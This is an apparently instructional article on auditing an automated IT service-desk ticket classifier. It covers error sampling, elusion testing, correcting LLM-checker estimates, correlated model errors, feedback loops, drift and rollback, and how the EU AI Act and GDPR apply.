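For severe errors, the desk needs a separate sample from the tickets most likely to contain them. The earlier detector for hidden harassment complaints flagged 709 tickets a month, including four of the five real ones. An auditor who reads 100 tickets drawn from those 709 has about a 46% chance of finding at least one complaint, compared with 7% for 100 tickets drawn from all the automatic decisions. If the auditor includes the extra tickets in the overall error rate without weighting them, the desk will appear to have far more complaints than it does.

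Someone can look for misclassified tickets without a classifier by searching the Hardware queue for "my supervisor", "uncomfortable" or "reported this before", and the Access queue for "strange login". Like a keyword rule, a search misses tickets that are worded differently, so it can't provide an error rate.

The desk can also work backwards from problems that came to light some other way. *Early Detection of Security-Relevant Bug Reports using Machine Learning* (2021) identified 124 security reports across 79 GitHub projects by looking at bug reports linked to code changes already known to concern security. HR could similarly check whether an employee who complained in person had filed a ticket first.

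Lawyers have a standard procedure for checking what a search has missed. In a large lawsuit, software may search millions of documents for relevant ones, and nobody reads the rest. The *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, defines the null set as the discarded documents and elusion as the share of them that are relevant. In an elusion test, a person counts the relevant documents in a random sample from the null set. A drug company in the case objected to the expense, but the court found the test reasonable and proportionate and noted that the company had offered no evidence of the burden.

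In a patent dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL, a search that produced only 54 documents may have missed more than it found, even though its elusion rate was 0.08%. Favro, the court's special master, reports in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) that Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Since the estimate rests on two documents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 150 to 2,000.

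O2COOL then asked for one more keyword search, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro therefore questioned the test's reliability and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible, but the sample was not necessarily faulty. It covered one document in 246, so even a sound sample would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time.

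The usual sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on this sample size among lawyers. A two-point margin is little use for estimating a rate of 0.08%, because 2% of Deal Genius's null set is about 13,000 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size also give only a coarse estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search found.

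At the service desk, the null set for HR is every ticket the classifier did not label HR Support. An auditor can sample it to estimate how many HR tickets the classifier missed, then use the wording of any HR tickets in the sample to write better searches.

### Asking a second model to check every ticket

A person can label 300 tickets a month, but a second model can check all 7,050 decisions. But the share it flags differs from the error rate. The earlier error detector caught 80% of errors and flagged 10% of correct decisions, so it flagged 950 tickets (13.5%) when only 5% were wrong.

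*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting such figures with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978. It uses the checker's sensitivity (the share of errors it flags) and specificity (the share of correct decisions it leaves alone):

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the detector, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), which is 5%. But when errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the detector flagged 8% of correct decisions instead of 10%, the same 950 flags would give an estimated error rate of 7.6%. If it flagged 12%, the estimate would be 2.2%.

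*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of measured rates to two different models can bias the comparison between them and even reverse it. A desk that replaces its classifier should therefore measure the checker again. The formula also fails if the checker reports no errors, because no correction can recover missed errors from a count of zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked a working transaction assistant reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23.

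Prediction-powered inference, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), instead uses a random sample of human labels to correct the model's labels directly. The estimator is

error rate = *λ* × *g*(unchecked) + [*h*(sample) − *λ* × *g*(sample)]

where *g* is the share of tickets the model flags, *h* is the share a person finds wrong, and *λ* is a weight that controls how much the model's labels count. With *λ* = 0, the model's labels have no effect.

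Suppose the person finds 15 errors (5%) in the sample of 300 tickets. The model flags 24 of the same tickets (8%), including 12 of the 15 errors. It also flags 8.6% of the 6,750 tickets that nobody has checked. With *λ* = 1, the estimated error rate is 8.6% + (5% − 8%) = 5.6%. The model overstated the error rate by three points in the sample, so the formula subtracts three points from the model's figure for the unchecked tickets.

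This estimate is slightly less precise than one from the human labels alone, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points instead of 2.5. The model's 15 mistakes in the sample, as many as there were real errors, add noise. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this noise by choosing *λ* from the data. The best value is the covariance between the human and model labels, divided by the product of the variance of the model's labels and 1 + 300/6,750. Here it is 0.47, which gives an estimate of 5.3% and a margin of 2.0 points. The desk would need about 465 human labels to get the same margin without the model.

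According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the two sets of labels. In the example, the correlation is 0.61, so the saving is about 37%. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be only 9%.

The human labels must also come from a random sample of the same tickets, and there must be enough of them to choose *λ* sensibly. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.19 for 30 labels and 0.06 for 300. These thresholds are only rough minimums here, because right-or-wrong labels are not normally distributed and 15 errors are few for estimating a correlation.

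### Errors that models share

A checker is most useful if it is right where the classifier is wrong. Evidence suggests that this is least likely when the classifier is confident. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts against marking criteria. On the items where JEV, the decision model from Laskar and colleagues' test, made its most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors.

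*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern among leading models from different companies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the formula *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation], where *n* is the number of models, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

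Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in Hossain and colleagues' test, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation was much lower, at 0.07, between a leading model and a small open one. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would raise many false flags.

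Checking by a model catches some errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of them, and one review by Opus 4.6 plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different model. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of labels for tutoring conversations, models that rechecked their own work agreed more with people. Checks by a different model helped in some pairings and hurt in others.

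A desk can test its own pairing of classifier and checker by running the checker on the audit sample and counting how many of the human-identified errors it also flags. The desk should count high-scoring tickets separately, since a checker that catches most errors on tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 may catch almost none on those above 0.90.

### When auditors disagree

Some shared "errors" may occur on tickets that people also disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 language models with three trained coders, who labeled texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions as the models. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people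 and between people and models.

Experts also disagree about how to classify IT support cases. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Based Incident Resolution Recommendation System for IT Support* (2024), three experts judged whether each of 120 cases needed a single exchange or several. All three agreed on half of the cases, but agreement ranged from 80% for one product to 15% for another.

People also disagree with themselves. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes an annotator who rated visibility in 232 images in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact ratings. Under a simpler division into good and poor, the ratings agreed for 89% of the images rated for visibility both times. An auditor may likewise waver between Access and Administrative rights but answer consistently when asked whether the ticket reached a team that could deal with it. If one team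 handles both categories, it makes more sense to audit the routing than the exact category.

An auditor's mistakes distort the estimated error rate most where errors are rarest. Suppose an auditor misses 20% of wrong labels and wrongly rejects 2% of right ones. If the true error rate is 5%, the audit gives 5.9%, which is close enough. In the highest-confidence band, where the true rate is 0.6%, it gives about 2.5%, four times too high. A second person should therefore check every label the auditor rejects. To find errors the auditor missed, the second person should also label a random part of the sample without seeing the auditor's answers.

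The desk then needs a fair measure of how well its auditors agree. If two auditors each find 15 wrong labels among the 300 tickets, and 10 of these are the same, they agree on 290 tickets, or 97%. But they would agree on about 90% by chance because most labels are right. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by taking 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0.65 in this example. Asad and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.842 for the 382 bug reports that two of them labelled by hand.

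When a person and a model disagree, it isn't safe to assume that the person is right, and sometimes neither answer is clearly correct. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) compared human and model decisions about what an AI agent should be allowed to do. Researchers reviewed 20 records on which the two disagreed and attributed 10 to human error and 8 to model error, and judged 2 ambiguous. In *Issue Report Validation in an Industrial Context*, the researchers settled disagreements at a daily meeting with a third person and added to their list of patterns when a ticket didn't fit any existing pattern.

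If both answers are defensible, the desk should record the ticket as disputed instead of forcing a verdict. The two auditors above agree that 10 labels are wrong and disagree about another 10, so the error rate is between 3.3% and 6.7%, before allowing for chance. Many disputes over the same pair of categories suggest that the definitions need work, which retraining the classifier would not fix.

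### A weekly audit for the example desk

The desk's software makes about 1,630 automatic decisions a week. The plan below assumes an auditor needs two minutes to judge a ticket's team, priority and category.

| Task | Tickets a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Label a random sample blind, divided among the score bands as above | 75 | 2.5 |
| Have a second person label some of the same tickets, also blind | 15 | 0.5 |
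| Read tickets that the detector flags as possible HR complaints | 30 | 1.0 |
| Read the results of keyword searches in the wrong queues | 15 | 0.5 |
| Settle disagreements (two people, half an hour each) | – | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **135** | **5.5** |

The random part will find about six misroutes a week, too few for the corrections alone to justify 5.5 hours of work. The work is worth doing because it gives the desk an error rate it can use to set the threshold, and some warning when a new kind of error appears.

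An audit record should include the number of tickets audited, the errors found and the age of the evidence, since drift can make an old sample misleading. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) provides a template for such a record. For one period, it lists 6,643 past audits with 85 errors and an average age of 15 days. This evidence supported automatic approval of low-risk transactions but not automatic blocking. The record also shows that people reviewed 798 of that period's 3,267 transactions, 308 of them only as audits.

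One week's sample has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% may be chance. Combining four weeks of samples reduces the margin to two points, which is enough to detect a doubling of the error rate. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about a year of samples both before and after the change.

If the new expenses system sends 40 tickets a month to Purchase with scores above 0.90, the random sample has slightly more than a 50% chance of including one in the first month. The auditor then has to recognise that the ticket is part of a pattern, and could quickly confirm this by searching for the system's name.

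If the detector works as well as assumed, the plan has about a 91% chance of finding at least one hidden harassment complaint within three months. The desk would then know that the problem exists, but most of the other complaints would still go unread. To catch them, someone would have to read all 709 flagged tickets, which takes about 24 hours a month.

The plan offers almost no protection when the classifier confidently labels a complaint Hardware, the detector doesn't flag it and no keyword matches. Only the random sample can find such a complaint, and it covers about 2% of the most confident decisions. If one such complaint arrives every month, the desk can expect to wait more than four years before an auditor sees one.

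## Corrections, drift and retraining

The weekly audit gives the desk an error rate, but most corrections come from the people who handle the tickets. When the storage technician moves the finance-folder ticket to the permissions team, the employee gets help sooner. Whether the next version of the classifier routes similar tickets correctly depends on what the ticketing system records about the move.

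### Recording a correction

If the system replaces Storage with Access in the category field, the classifier's answer is lost. Nobody can count the error later, and the ticket looks like one the software got right. The desk should keep the original category, its confidence score and the version of the classifier that chose it, along with the new category, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (2026), which concerns railway rescheduling, describes similar label records. They also show whether each label came from a rule, a classifier or a person, so nobody can later mistake the software's answer for a human judgement.

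The record should also include the reason for each move, because moving a ticket doesn't always mean that the first label was wrong. Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2011) studied bug reassignments at Microsoft during the development of Windows Vista and found that passing a bug on can help find the best person to fix it. In a ticket system, the storage technician might free space on a full disk and then ask the permissions team to restore the employee's access, in which case storage was the right first team. If the desk trains its next classifier on the final team, the classifier will learn to send such tickets straight to permissions and skip the necessary storage work.

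Tickets also change as people discuss them. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes software that identifies which support tickets at ByteDance's cloud service need urgent attention. In five months, the software processed 20,066 tickets containing 654,901 messages, or about 33 per ticket. A label that fits a ticket after 33 messages may depend on facts that were missing when the classifier first processed it, so the record should include the ticket's text from that time.

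A one-click menu could cover the main reasons for a change: "wrong from the start", "our part is done", "new information" and "sharing the workload". Changes made by other software need a separate mark, or the label loop on gemini-cli would enter the training data as thousands of corrections.

### Grafana's triage bot

Grafana, which makes software for monitoring dashboards, sends corrections to people instead of straight into a training set. According to its *Announcement*, posted on its forum by October 2024, a bot uses a language model to label new issues from the community, and each label belongs to a team. If the label is wrong, members of the team that received the issue reassign it and give feedback to the bot's creators. The company also asks outside users to report mistakes.

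According to Beltran's *Docs*, the bot's documentation, the model chooses from a list of labels, and a separate program looks up the team that owns each one. The prompt and the list are files in the same public repository as Grafana's code, and anyone who adds a label must also name its owner.

This arrangement lets a person consider why an error happened before changing anything. One misrouted issue may need no change to the prompt, while ten similar ones may show that two labels overlap. But reporting an error is a separate task from reassigning the issue, so a busy engineer can send the issue to the right team without reporting the error, and the bot then makes the same mistake next time.

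Beltran also gives a simple test for a broken bot. The list of unlabelled issues should stay empty, and if it grows beyond five, the bot has probably stopped working. The test can't detect wrong labels, because the list would still be empty if the bot gave every issue the same label.

### An unchanged label is not a confirmed label

Many teams reuse the labels in their tracker as training data. According to its description, dotnet's *issue labeler*, a tool for projects connected with Microsoft's .NET programming platform, learns from its mistakes as long as people correct wrong labels by hand. Without those corrections, the wrong labels look the same as the right ones in the training data.

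The example desk misroutes about 350 of the 7,050 tickets it routes automatically each month. Suppose staff correct the category on 40% of the misrouted tickets. On the others, a technician may have moved the ticket to another queue without changing the category, or solved the problem even though it belonged to someone else. About 210 tickets a month, or 3% of those routed automatically, then enter the training data with wrong labels that are treated as correct. After a year, the data contains about 2,500 wrong labels.

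These errors can do harm even at 3%, because a classifier makes the same mistake on similar tickets. If they fell at random, they would probably do little harm, because correctly labelled tickets with similar wording would far outnumber them. For example, the desk's classifier wrongly labels 40 tickets a month about a new expenses system as Purchase. If staff correct 40% of them, 16 have the right label and 24 still have the wrong one. A new classifier that learned these proportions exactly would give Purchase a probability of 60%, which is the desk's threshold. If staff corrected only 20%, it would give Purchase a probability of 80% and keep misrouting the tickets without a human check.

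The errors that remain after review may also be the ones with the highest confidence scores. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in images. Those who were shown the model's uncertainty edited low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who were not. This saves effort if the uncertainty estimates are good, but leaves confident errors in the data if they are not.

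Some .NET projects ask for explicit confirmation by giving a new issue the label "untriaged" along with the software's choice of area. The area's owner removes "untriaged" after reviewing the issue. A desk could likewise train only on labels that a person has chosen, corrected or confirmed. Schroeder and colleagues found that people who see a suggestion tend to agree with it, so a confirmed label is still weaker evidence than one chosen without seeing a suggestion.

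Clicks can be even weaker evidence. At ByteDance, staff voted on 472 of the 2,012 tickets that the software escalated (23%), and about 81% of these votes approved the escalation. If a person doesn't vote but follows the link in the notice to the ticket's chat, the system counts that as indirect approval, even though opening the chat is also how someone would discover that the escalation was a mistake.

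### Selective labels

Researchers use the term selective labels for cases in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases that person. A model trained on released defendants therefore has no outcomes for those the judges detained. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar, long-standing problem in medicine called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many cases a cheaper test misses among the rest.

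At the example desk, the threshold determines which tickets people label. They label the 2,950 tickets below it and seldom check the 7,050 above it. A bail record leaves a missing outcome blank, but the desk records the classifier's own label for tickets that nobody checks.

Training only on the 2,950 tickets that people labelled would remove those answers, but it would also leave few ordinary password resets in the training data, because people labelled the tickets that the previous classifier had difficulty with. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to use only the cases whose outcomes a decision-maker has observed.

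Selective labels can distort tests as well as training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on earlier votes and tested it on 160 tickets, all of which the deployed software had escalated. Nobody had voted on the 18,054 tickets the software had not escalated, so the test could not include any emergency among them. The best version caught 91.2% of the test tickets that deserved escalation and had an F1 score of 0.86. If 81% of the test tickets deserved escalation, as in the votes overall, a rule that escalated every ticket would have scored 0.90. This test therefore can't establish that the fine-tuned model is better in daily use, though it may well be.

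### How errors grow when a model learns from itself

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of systems that influence their own data, distinguishes two kinds of feedback loop. In a model feedback loop, decisions based on earlier predictions determine the data for later training, as with the uncorrected Purchase labels. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes what happens, and the outcome becomes training data. The laptop ticket could create an outcome feedback loop, because closing it as solved seems to confirm the Hardware label.

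*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining can make a classifier more useful and more biased at the same time. Suppose 70% of tickets that mention a "shared drive" belong to Access and 30% to Storage. A classifier that always picks the likelier category labels all of them Access and is right 70% of the time. Unless people correct its mistakes, the next training set will contain no tickets with those words labeled Storage.

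Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated the process with hospital records. Their model predicted whether intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours. They trained it on records from 1996 to 1998 and updated it with each later year's records up to 2019. In the main simulations, whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the recorded outcome to a death. The model got worse over the years, but a hospital might not notice, because the changed outcomes can make such a model appear to improve.

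Correcting a random half of the wrong predictions protected the model better than halving their number with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold removes only errors close to the threshold, whereas random corrections also remove confident ones. Adam and colleagues also tried to find the corrupted labels automatically. On income data, three methods found randomly planted errors better than chance, but errors from the loop were harder to find. On credit data, none of the three found the loop's errors better than chance.

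The simulations often used false-alarm rates of 10% or 20% and usually assumed that nobody corrected anything, so a desk with 3% wrong labels should deteriorate more slowly, if at all. The result about random corrections still supports blind audits. The example desk's plan produces about 3,900 randomly sampled labels a year. The desk should keep some of them out of training and test every new version of the classifier on them, because on labels left by the old classifier, a new version would score higher for repeating the old one's mistakes.

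### A Swiss banking desk over six months

A classifier can also become less accurate because the tickets change (drift). Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann (2026), in *From POC to production*, measured this on about 12,000 support requests that business customers in banking had sent over several years. Each request belonged to one of 78 business units. The largest unit had more than 1,400 requests, and about half of the units had fewer than 100.

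The first classifiers were two neural language models, which reached 71.6% and 75.9% accuracy and took about 12 hours to train. In trials before launch, they were overconfident and highly sensitive to drift. They also missed obvious clues. In banking, "pain" names a family of payment messages. Searching for that word identified payment tickets almost perfectly, but the neural model classified only 88% of those tickets correctly.

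A support vector machine that counted short sequences of letters did better, at 78.1%, and trained in 17 seconds. The final system was an ensemble in which the support vector machine proposed five business units, a simpler model proposed three, and a small ranking model chose among them. This raised accuracy only to 79.6%, but the calibration error was 0.036, compared with 0.34 for the support vector machine alone. Many of the support vector machine's scores must have been too low, because overconfidence could account for an error of at most 0.22, even if every ticket had been given a score of 1.0.

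Tuggener and colleagues then collected about 2,000 tickets from a later six-month period. The ensemble's accuracy was 78.0%, a drop of 1.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. The support vector machine's accuracy fell by about three points, to 75%.

This is encouraging for a desk with stable teams, but the figures come from a single organisation and are averaged over six months, so a bad fortnight after a product launch would hardly affect them. The later test also reports accuracy without calibration. A desk that uses a threshold needs to know whether a ticket scored 0.80 is still as likely to be classified correctly six months later.

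### Where drift comes from and what to do about it

New products bring words that the classifier has never seen, as with the expenses system. Reorganisations change which team should receive a ticket, even when the wording of tickets stays the same. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment of helpdesk email tickets* (Mandal, Malhotra and colleagues, 2018) describes an IBM system that assigned over 40,000 emails a month. Its customers often renamed, split or merged teams suddenly, and the trained model could not assign emails to the new ones. IBM let staff write rules that overrode the model. The rules also covered the smallest teams, which IBM left out of training. These made up about 80% of all teams but together received only 2% of tickets.

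The classifier can change as well, and a prompt change that seems only to tidy the text can send more tickets to the wrong team. Tuggener and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to remove greetings and other clutter from tickets before classification, with a detailed prompt about what to keep. The support vector machine's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.2%, apparently because the cleaning removed useful words. Giving it both the original and the cleaned text raised accuracy to 79.0%.

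The signs of drift differ with the cause, and so does the best response:

| Cause | What the desk may notice | Immediate response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | Similar errors in the audit; an unfamiliar name in one category | A rule sends tickets with that name to a person | Add a category if needed, label examples and retrain |
| Reorganised team | A jump in transfers between the same two teams | A rule redirects tickets to the new team | Update the labels on old tickets and retrain |
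| Outage | A sudden rise in tickets with similar wording | A person links them to one incident | Limit their number in the training data |
| New model or prompt | Scores or category totals shift on the release date | Return to the earlier version | Find the cause and test again |
| Gradual change in wording | More errors in the audit over several months | Raise the threshold to lower coverage | Retrain |
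| Overlapping categories | Auditors keep disagreeing about the same pair | Send disputed tickets to a person | Merge or redefine the categories |

Coverage is a useful early signal because the desk can measure it daily without labelling anything. At a threshold of 0.60 it averages 70.5%. With about 476 tickets a working day, chance alone can move it between roughly 66% and 75%. One day at 67% therefore means little, but a whole week at 67% suggests that something has changed. Steady coverage doesn't prove that tickets are being classified correctly, since the classifier may be just as confident about the expenses tickets it misfiles.

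A desk should also plan for changes it makes itself. GitLab asks product managers to open an issue whenever they change certain labels, because much of its automation depends on those labels. According to dotnet's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if nobody retrains the model after a label is deleted, .NET's labeler can predict that label and so recreate it. The same page says that busy projects with stable labels can go years without retraining. It forbids unattended retraining on a schedule and requires a person to start the process and review the test results before the new model goes into use.

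A desk may want to discard old tickets because their labels may name teams that no longer exist. But tickets from before automation have labels that people chose, and Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did more damage when each one discarded older data. If a team has only changed its name or merged with another, the desk can relabel the old tickets and keep them.

### Replacing a version and going back

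A more accurate classifier can still fail on tickets that the old one got right. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that tests of overall performance hide these new errors. In Tuggener and colleagues' figures, replacing Naive Bayes, their simpler model, with the support vector machine would raise accuracy from 76.2% to 78.1%. About 6% of all tickets would go from wrong to right, and about 4% from right to wrong. At the example desk, that 4% would be roughly 420 new errors a month, and teams that had learned the old classifier's usual mistakes would not expect them.

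Running both versions for a while can reveal these tickets. ByteDance ran both for two months and escalated a ticket if either version recommended it. A service desk can't send a ticket to two teams so easily, but it could let the old version route the tickets, log the new version's answers and have a person label a sample of the tickets on which the two versions differ.

The desk can return to an earlier model only if it has kept a copy. .NET's labeler keeps a backup when a new model replaces the active one, but GitHub deletes any backup that goes unused for seven days, according to *Troubleshooting*, a page of the labeler's documentation. The example desk needs about four weeks of audits to detect even a doubling of its error rate. Such a backup would be gone by then, so the desk should keep old versions for several months. The model alone may not be enough. In *model rollback*, the energy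 company Equinor advises its staff to tag each model with the matching version of the code, so that they can also restore the software environment and settings. If the desk uses a hosted language model, it can save the prompt, but the provider may withdraw the model.

Restoring the old classifier doesn't correct the labels the faulty one already applied. If each record includes the classifier's version number, the desk can find those tickets, send the open ones through triage again and keep the unconfirmed labels out of the next training set.

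### Whether staff lose the skill to triage

All of these responses assume that staff can still classify tickets well. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice may apply to them, but nobody seems to have measured the effect directly among service-desk staff. Research on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, mostly concerns how people act while they have the software's advice, and doesn't show how well they would work without it after a year of using it.

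The closest evidence is indirect and comes from IsBank, where clerks took about two and a half months to regain their accuracy after a reorganisation. They were assigning reports every day, so their accuracy fell because of outdated knowledge rather than lost skill. Their recovery suggests that people learn about an organisation's changes by handling its tickets. Staff who see only deferred tickets might learn more slowly, and new employees who study past tickets may learn the classifier's mistakes along with its correct labels.

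Staff numbers may be a more immediate problem than skill. Staff at the example desk triage about 140 tickets a day, and they would have to triage 476 if the desk switched the classifier off.

The blind audit can give staff some practice, especially if they take turns at it. The desk could also give each person the same 20 ordinary tickets every few months, without the classifier's labels, and compare the answers with labels experienced colleagues agreed on. Falling scores would show that the cost of human triage in the threshold calculation is now too low.

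## What law and standards require when the stakes are low

Most of the checks described so far are good practice, but no AI law requires them for an ordinary service desk. European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, and a ticket classifier can become one of them if an organisation uses it to rank people's claims or decide which employee gets which work.

### The oversight duty in Article 14

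The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One of these duties is human oversight. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

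Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment and public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a limited list avoids unnecessary burdens for most AI systems in those areas. Annex III does not include sorting employees' IT requests, so the example desk has no duty under Article 14, no matter how few labels its staff check.

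A laptop request that contains a harassment complaint doesn't make the classifier high-risk, because the risk category depends on the system's intended purpose. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. Human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is minor enough for an exemption.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

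If the example desk is in the EU, it must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, because this duty applies to deployers of any AI system. The Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level of literacy. Showing triage staff which categories the classifier most often confuses would be a sensible measure.

### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions under which a system on the list can avoid high-risk status: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives classifying incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task.

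The exemption seems to describe ticket sorting, but an ordinary IT desk doesn't need it because its classifier isn't on the list. The exemption matters to organisations such as public benefits offices.

The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. It covers software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, but not software that marks documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them, because this can influence the person who assesses them. The legal consequences of labelling a benefits application therefore depend on what the label is used for. Software that only recommends who should assess the application falls outside the listed use, while software that assesses and prioritises applications for unemployment support is high-risk because the order affects when people get help.

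Similarly, a program that finds incomplete forms and returns them to applicants may qualify for the exemption, but one that flags possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler investigates every flag, because the flag itself can delay a payment.

An organisation can also lose the exemption by connecting two programs. The draft treats linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. Labelling an application "incomplete" may be procedural, but probably not if a second program rejects everything with that label. The "invalid" label on the Claude Code tracker had a similar effect, though no one's benefits depended on it.

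A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Emergencies, employees' behaviour and profiling

Software that classifies emergency calls is high-risk even when a human call-taker makes the final decision. Under the draft, "calls" can include text messages. An employee might report chest pain in an IT ticket, but that doesn't change the legal status of the desk's classifier, because the classifier is not intended for emergency communications. The desk still needs a rule that sends such a ticket to a person immediately.

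A service desk's software is more likely to be classified as high-risk because of how it treats employees. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. Choosing a team for a ticket doesn't normally involve either, but choosing a technician can. One of the European Commission's examples is a law firm whose software scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to email, then uses the scores to distribute client matters. That system is high-risk because who gets interesting or lucrative work can affect careers. Software that assigns work only by availability, location or a required qualification isn't covered by this category.

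A desk's software might send printer faults to whichever technician has closed the most of them. This count describes past behaviour, even though it isn't a performance rating, and a technician with a low count may still be able to fix a printer. Assigning tickets this way therefore probably falls on the high-risk side of the draft's distinction. Requiring a printer qualification that the job really needs would be safer.

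AI systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance are also on the list. A desk supervising a low-risk system could therefore create a high-risk one, for example if it has AI score its reviewers on planted errors and report the scores to their manager. The draft treats a tool differently if it helps workers by showing possible mistakes only to them.

Any system on the list loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as reliability or performance at work. Profiling alone doesn't put a system on the list, so a tool that predicts which employees will file repeat tickets is high-risk only if its purpose is listed.

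A service desk may have to take on the provider's duties if it changes what a tool is for. Adding "give urgent tickets to the fastest technician" to a general language model's prompt could be enough of a change.

### When data protection law reaches a ticket

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to most tickets because they contain information about people. Misrouting a harassment complaint to the hardware team could be a personal data breach, because it exposes the complaint to staff who had no reason to see it.

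Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for explicit consent. Routing a laptop request rarely has such effects. But if software rejects a request for disability equipment without anyone reading it, the rule could well apply.

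A label can sometimes count as an automated decision in law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. A court might reason similarly about a priority label that staff always follow, if the label led to a delay that did serious harm.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of the rule, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The change is not retroactive. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework with safeguards. An organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

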